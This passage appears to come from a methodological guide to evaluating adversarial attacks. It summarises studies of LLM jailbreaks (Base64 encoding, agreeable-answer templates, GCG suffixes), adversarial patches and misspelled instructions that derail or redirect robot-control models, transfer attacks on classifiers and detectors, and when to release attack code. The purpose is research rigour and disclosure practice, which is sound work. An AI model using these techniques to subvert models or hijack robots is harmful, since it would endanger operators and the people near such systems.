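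In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent 520 harmful requests to seven open-weight models and switched three elements of the prompt on or off: a safety instruction, a template telling the model to begin with an agreeable phrase if it knew the answer, and the attack. One attack rewrote each request in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The table shows this attack's results on three models with the safety instruction on.

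| Model | Base64 and template | Base64 only | Template only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr, trained on example answers | 96.2% | 0% | 80.4% |
| Mistral, trained on example answers | 85.2% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Zephyr, trained further on preferences | 11.7% | Under 1% | 20.0% |

A paper reporting only the 96.2% might credit Base64 with a success that the template mostly achieved without it. On the last model, encoding the request made the attack work less often. The safety instruction didn't have a consistent effect either. When it was added on another Mistral model, Base64's success rate fell from 16.5% to 8.3%, while the rate for an attack that appends a string of odd tokens rose from 8% to 15%.

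Machado and colleagues tested these differences as though each condition had used different requests, so they lost the advantage of pairing. The largest gaps are too big for that to matter. They also surveyed 40 papers on language-model safety and found that only four used any statistical methods, and only two used them to examine success rates.

For a first attack, the author should report the whole prompt and run every control with it. If the attack comes with a template, the template on its own is one of the controls.

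Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the compute budget or the success rate to make a comparison fair. The researcher can give two methods 1,000 queries each and compare how many documents they misroute, or measure how many queries each needs to misroute 10% of them. If one method misroutes 30% with 1,000 queries and the other 20% with 200, neither quantity is matched and the results don't show which method is better. Matching is unnecessary if one method succeeds more often with fewer queries, because it is better on both counts. Measuring a method at a single operating point can be misleading. GCG appears to need a lot of compute in papers that use its default number of steps, but Beyer and colleagues found that it reached substantial success rates with far fewer steps.

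### Many documents, one classifier

Machado and colleagues also compared training methods, using the two Zephyr models in the table. The second is a further-trained version of the first and was much harder to attack. With 520 requests, they could be confident that these two models differ. But they couldn't establish from one pair of models that the same training would make other models safer, even with 50,000 requests.

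The routing researcher would make this mistake if she pooled results from several offices. Suppose she runs the generator on the classifiers at five more offices, with 900 eligible documents each, and it succeeds on 41%, 30%, 27%, 12% and 10%, an average of 24%. Treating the 4,500 outcomes as independent gives an interval of about 23% to 25%, which describes only the average over those five classifiers. For a claim about offices in general, she has only five observations, and the interval for the average is about 8% to 40%. Even this wider interval assumes she picked the offices at random. She should print all five rates, because the average hides how badly the generator did at two of the offices.

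An attack that works on every target tested may still fail on many others. The reasoning behind the rule of three applies to targets as well as documents. If an attack works on all five randomly chosen targets, it could still fail on up to 45% of targets overall.

### Choosing further targets

A held-out target is one that the researcher didn't use while designing or tuning the attack. If she tries five classifiers, drops the two where the attack does badly and adjusts its settings on the rest, she has no held-out target left. She would do better to name the final targets in advance and report the results for all of them.

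Targets can differ in architecture, training and defence, and the researcher can change one at a time to learn which differences matter. She might attack a classifier with another architecture trained on the same letters, then one with the original architecture trained on another office's letters. Next she could put a spelling corrector in front of the original classifier. A target that differs in all three ways is a harder test of how widely the attack works, but a failure is more difficult to explain.

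The variety of targets matters more than their number. Yu, Gu and colleagues pointed out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) that researchers had mostly tested attacks on convolutional networks, image models that share some of the same biases. They retested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types. Adversarial examples made on one model fooled others less often than earlier tests had suggested, and the ranking of the attacks changed. Li, Guo and colleagues criticised tests with too few targets in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) and built a benchmark with 25 models.

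Whether adversarial examples transfer between models can depend more on training than on architecture. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two image classifiers with the same architecture, only one of which was trained to resist adversarial examples. Images made by PGD to fool the ordinary classifier fooled the resistant one 0.4% of the time, while images made to fool the resistant one fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. The 0.4% rate is low partly because the resistant classifier is hard to fool at all, since even direct PGD attacks on it succeeded on only 32.2% of images.

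The new target may also perform a different task. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a generator only against models that classify everyday images, then tested it on seven other tasks, including recognising birds, cars and aircraft. Testing on these tasks supports a broader claim than testing on seven more models of everyday images would have.

The inputs can change along with the target. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one jailbreak succeeded on 58% of requests from one source and 83% from another, against the same model. If the researcher uses each office's own letters, part of any difference between offices may come from the letters. Running the same letters through both classifiers would separate the effect of the letters from that of the classifier, as long as the offices have the same departments.

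### What transfer shows

The claim that an attack works on other targets can mean that its adversarial examples transfer or that its procedure also works on those targets. The researcher can test transfer by sending her edited documents unchanged to a new classifier. She can test the procedure by running the generator again and letting it query the new classifier.

Transfer without any queries is good evidence that two models share a weakness, but test conditions can exaggerate it. Wang and colleagues tested images altered by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, a common budget. PGD images made on an ordinary network fooled other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time on average, compared with 78.5% when the source was a network trained to resist attacks. The size of the change can't explain this gap alone, because the budget was the same. The resistant source may have produced changes that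 damage parts of an image any classifier needs. At a quarter of that budget, the success rate of the best attack designed for transfer fell from 71.9% to 14.3%.

They also used only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. Such images may be easier than average, and adding a weak model to the comparison removes more of the hard ones. Every new target needs its own control with random changes of the same size.

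High transfer rates may also hold only between similar defences. Wang and colleagues attacked eight defences that clean up an image before classifying it, using images prepared on a ninth, and succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at the smaller budget. All nine defences used the same classifier, which Wang and colleagues kept fixed to isolate the effect of the cleaning. The result suggests that breaking one such defence can expose others, but the experiment did not test the images against defences with a different classifier.

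An attack may transfer poorly because it is overfitted to one target or because it was weak from the start. *SCOOTER* (2025) checked for overfitting by testing six attacks, all made for one image classifier, on four other models. The attacks that transferred poorly had also done poorly on their original target, which suggests they were weak rather than overfitted.

A low transfer rate doesn't show that the new target is safe. Uesato and colleagues note that transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are, so a model can resist adversarial examples made for another model and still be vulnerable to many made for it. Suppose the second office's classifier routes all 288 original letters correctly but misroutes the edited versions of 40 of them, or 14%. Suppose also that the generator succeeds on 27% of the office's eligible documents when it can query that classifier. The 27% is evidence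 that the generator works on the second classifier, while the 14% gives a rough idea of how often an attacker without access to it could succeed.

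## How first attacks fared once others could be compared with them

In 2024, Wang, Liu and colleagues published adversarial patches against models that control robot arms. They could compare the patches only with their own controls and an attack adapted from image classification. Other groups have since attacked the same kind of model, and some used earlier attacks as baselines, so we can now see which early findings depended on particular robots, goals or rules.

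### The first baselines for robot attacks

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA, the same model as in the 2024 study, by altering the instruction, the image or both. They wrote that no existing baseline directly fitted their setting, and named the two closest. The closest for images was UADA, an objective introduced in the 2024 study, though their main results table has no separate row for it. The closest for instructions was GCG, the string-appending jailbreak that Jones and colleagues had already used on robots.

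They also built four new versions of GCG. Each favours a particular kind of wording change, such as replacing "the black bowl" with "the one", and can only swap a word for another of the same grammatical type. The table gives the average failure rate over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Attack | Tasks failed |
|---|---:|
| GCG, the earlier attack | 79.2% |
| New version, vague references | 74.1% |
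| New version, changed attributes | 56.4% |
| New version, negation | 52.3% |
| New version, blurred positions | 39.9% |
| Random code added after the instruction | 82.3% |
| Black and white specks on the image | 84.9% |

The earlier attack, plain GCG, beat all four new versions on average. Yan and colleagues explain that it doesn't have to preserve the instruction's structure, so this is another case of looser constraints raising a success rate. With only five trials per task, the five-point gap between plain GCG and the best new version could also be due to chance.

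Adding random code or specks takes no access to the model's internals, yet both did better than GCG. Random noise had done little harm in the 2024 study, so the harm isn't the same for every kind and strength of noise. The 2025 results table doesn't give the failure rate with untouched inputs. With Gaussian noise, a smoother kind, 48.5% of tasks failed, but readers can't tell how many of those the robot would have failed anyway.

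The basic finding that patches make these robots fail held up. The robots failed about three-quarters of the time when the patches resembled objects on the table, and every time when the patches were on the robot's arm.

### From making a robot fail to choosing what it does

A more demanding goal is to make the robot complete a different task chosen by the attacker. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two earlier attacks with this goal as baselines. Action Attack alters the image until the robot's actions match a recording of the attacker's task. TRAP also matches the reasoning that some models write out before acting.

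Recordings become less useful once an attack starts to work, because the robot moves into positions they don't cover. The new method, TRACO, runs the robot under attack and finds where it stops making progress. It then gives the same model the attacker's instruction at that point to get the action it would take, and adjusts the image to produce that action.

With small changes to the whole image, Action Attack succeeded 46.9% of the time on average across five models, and TRACO 85.2%. Action Attack's rate ranged from 11.6% to 76.4% across those models, and was 8.8% on a sixth model, tested with patches in a different simulator. An attack's success rate in its first paper is therefore a poor guide to how it will do as a baseline elsewhere. TRACO's lead was smaller with patches on the first five models, where it averaged 53.5% and Action Attack averaged 46.6%. Action Attack did better on one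 of those models.

Ye and colleagues then tested TRAP, with and without TRACO, on the sixth model. They kept the patches fixed and changed the user's instruction or the model.

| Test condition | TRAP | TRAP with TRACO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original instruction | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| Same instruction, reworded | 24.4% | 19.6% |
| Same instruction, extra context | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| Different version of the model | 9.6% | 12.0% |

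When the instruction was reworded, both attacks lost most of their success and their ranking reversed. A first paper that tested only the original wording would have found a real weakness but greatly overstated how reliably an attacker could exploit it.

On a physical arm, TRACO succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and Action Attack in 4 of 15. If the two were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

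Action Attack had more computing time than TRACO in the simulated comparison, about 396 minutes per task against 89. But TRACO had the advantage of being able to run the robot about 50 times per task while preparing the attack. An attacker without that access couldn't use TRACO.

These rates can't be compared with the near-total failure rates in the 2024 study, because making a robot fail is much easier than making it do a task the attacker chose. Random noise hardly ever made the robot do that task. An attack designed only to cause failure, such as UADA, would probably score close to zero too, so it would be a poor baseline for this goal.

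### Papers that still had no baseline

Researchers kept proposing attacks with new goals. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) looked for small misspellings that send a robot to the wrong place. In one example, a robot told to put a bowl on the "staove" puts it on a plate. The attack succeeded between 82.8% and 97.5% of the time on nine models, and the main results table includes no other attack.

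The paper explains that the closest earlier attack, by Jones and colleagues, isn't a suitable comparison because it makes a robot repeat a chosen movement, while the new attack has to make the robot carry out a whole task that the instruction doesn't name. The researchers also checked that each robot could do both the user's task and the attacker's when asked directly, and counted only the cases where it could. It would have been useful to include random misspellings of the same length in the table, with as many tries as the search had.

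Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a weaker case for using no baseline in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*. They placed a small patterned sphere near two robot models and described their work as the first systematic analysis of physical attacks on mainstream models of this kind. They cite the 2024 study and call it limited to specific models and tasks, but they didn't run its attack. They say they couldn't get the gradients it needs from their target models. They could still have made a patch using OpenVLA and wrapped it around the sphere.

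They also report no test with a plain sphere. On one model, the attack lowered the average success rate by 32.3 percentage points in uncluttered scenes. Irrelevant objects, together with changes in lighting and materials, had lowered it by over 20 points without any attack, so an ordinary ball might cause some of the drop. The ablation partly addresses this, because a sphere optimised only to make the movements jerky lowered success by 8.2 points, which suggests that an object's mere presence accounts for little of the 32.3.

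### LGV against a defended classifier

LGV, a 2022 attack on image classifiers, trains a stand-in model a little further, collects the slightly different models this produces, and makes images that fool them. *RobustBlack*, which shares an author with LGV, re-tested it along with other black-box attacks. According to its introduction, LGV's success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a 2020 defence that trains the classifier on adversarial examples.

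The detailed results give slightly different rates, 90.11% and 2.92%, for two classifiers with the same architecture, one of them defended. This comparison is cleaner because only the training differs, and the collapse is just as clear.

The defence also changed the ranking. LGV and another attack, TREMBA, succeeded about 90% of the time against the undefended classifier, while SignFlip stayed below 40%. Against the defended one, Square Attack did best, at 16.1%, and SignFlip reached 4.3%, ahead of TREMBA at 3.6% and LGV. SignFlip and Square Attack rely only on the target's outputs, so a mismatch between the stand-in and the target can't affect them.

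AutoAttack, which had full access to the defended classifier, still succeeded against it 43.8% of the time, so LGV missed most of the failures that existed. For some attacks, the stand-in model was part of the problem. Against a stronger defence, BASES, which uses several stand-ins, succeeded 1.3% of the time with ordinary stand-ins and 12.6% after the researchers added defended ones. LGV didn't gain as consistently from a defended stand-in.

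The re-test reproduced the high success rates on undefended classifiers, but those rates were a poor guide to how LGV would perform against a defence that was already two years old when LGV came out.

### Object detectors under one protocol

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and names them. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) ran four attacks on the same images and detectors and scored them with the same measures.

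Winter and colleagues found that papers used $\epsilon$, the symbol for the perturbation budget, in different ways. For one attack it limits the total change to any pixel, and for another the change at each step. A third attack, OSFD, changed pixels by up to 7 with $\epsilon$ set to 5. They therefore measured the finished images. OSFD had the smallest maximum change per pixel, but by a measure designed to match human perception, its images were more distorted than those of an attack that changed pixels by up to 10.

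Two other attacks were left out after preliminary tests. TOG had cut one detector's accuracy score from 78.7% to 1.9%, but on another implementation of the same detector, its images lowered the score only from 75.8% to 59.5%. AFOG cut a detector's score to 13.2% at the image size it worked with, but the score was 66.6% after the images were resized to their original dimensions. Both attacks depended on details that a reader could easily overlook, though neither result makes the original successes false.

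OSFD was the strongest of the four attacks in the benchmark. OSFD images made on one older detector lowered the accuracy scores of six detectors by at least 84% of their original values, but lowered the score of DINO, a newer design, by only 27%. Images made on a detector that shares a component type with DINO lowered DINO's score by 40%. The other three attacks lowered it by less than 5%. Tests on only the six older detectors would have given good evidence that the attack transfers to similar detectors, but not that it transfers to others.

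A common score can also understate how well an attack works. PhantomSponges is designed to add imaginary objects while leaving the real ones detected, so it does little damage to a detector's overall accuracy even when it succeeds. Winter and colleagues added separate scores for finding objects and for naming them. Later researchers can calculate such scores for an old attack only if they have the detector's original outputs or can run the attack again.

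### What a first paper should release

Winter and colleagues had to leave out attacks that make objects vanish from a detector's output, because no recent one had public code. Some of those attacks may be very strong, but the benchmark couldn't include them. Researchers who propose a new attack should therefore publish at least their code for the attack, the controls and the scoring.

Researchers should identify the exact target, including the model weights, the software version and every step that prepares the input. TOG and AFOG show why a model's name isn't enough to identify it. If the target is a closed model that its owner may change, researchers should record the test dates and save the raw responses.

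Researchers should also publish the altered inputs and the outcome for every input, with and without the attack. Others need these records to make paired comparisons and check the arithmetic. The sphere paper gives an average success rate of 57.1% for one model without the attack, but its 13 task results average 59.5%. Readers can find this error because the paper prints the result for each task. The error is small and doesn't affect the reported drop of 32.3 points.

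Papers need to report an attack's budget in enough detail for others to match it. The budget includes the size of the change in the finished output, the number of queries and attempts, the running time and hardware, and any other access, such as TRACO's practice runs on the robot. Releasing the random seeds lets others repeat a run and see how much the result varies.

Authors have an obvious reason to leave out failed variants, but reporting them saves others from repeating the work and shows how many versions the headline result was chosen from. Yan and colleagues included results in which their new versions performed worse than GCG, and Ye and colleagues included the case in which Action Attack outperformed TRACO. These results gave readers a more accurate picture of both methods.

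Reviewers' decisions can matter as much as the outputs. In an invented example, another group builds a generator for the routing test and gets 342 of the same 900 documents misrouted (38%), while the first generator got 288 (32%). The new group's reviewers are more lenient about changes in meaning. If the routing researcher released all 360 of her apparent successes with her reviewers' decisions, the new reviewers can judge them too. If they accept the original 288 and 40 of the 72 her reviewers rejected, her generator's rate rises to 328 out of 900, or about 36%, and the new generator's lead shrinks from six percentage points to less than two.

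Her documents are letters to a real office, so they may be confidential. If they are, she could release the outcomes by document number and repeat the test on a public collection of letters.

### When the outputs could harm live systems

The strongest reason to hold something back is that a working attack may take much less skill to use than to create. Yang and colleagues needed about a week on a powerful processor to optimise their sphere's pattern, and on a physical robot the sphere kept about 82% of the effect it had in simulation. Anyone with the pattern file could skip that week and print the sphere. Nobody can take the file back after release, and owners of vulnerable robots may need months to fix them.

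But keeping an attack's code secret protects weak claims. If authors choose who gets the code, they can refuse the people most likely to find a mistake, and newcomers may have no way to ask. Secrecy also does little to stop attackers when the idea is simple enough to rebuild from the paper, as misspelled instructions may be.

Defenders also need access to an attack's code. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that correcting the spelling of instructions cut their attack's success on one model from 95.1% to 31.8%, and replacing each instruction with the nearest known command cut it to 7.4%. An attacker who knew about the correction might look for changes that still work after it is applied. Without the code, other researchers would have to rebuild the search before they could test that.

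Authors can usually separate what others need for a comparison from what an attacker could use immediately. They can publish the code with a public or deliberately weakened target, along with the outcomes and judge decisions. They can send the outputs that work on a live system to its operator and set a date for releasing them. If they publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld files at once, readers can later confirm that the files haven't changed. Until the files are released, an independent group could run the original attack and new ones on the same inputs.

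A delay doesn't remove the risk, because an attacker can use the published code against a new target. TRAP's patches rarely worked on a different version of the model, but that doesn't show whether patches made for that version would work. A delay is also less useful when the target's weights are public, since its developer can't repair copies already downloaded. For a live service that its operator can fix, a short delay seems worthwhile, provided the release date is set in advance.
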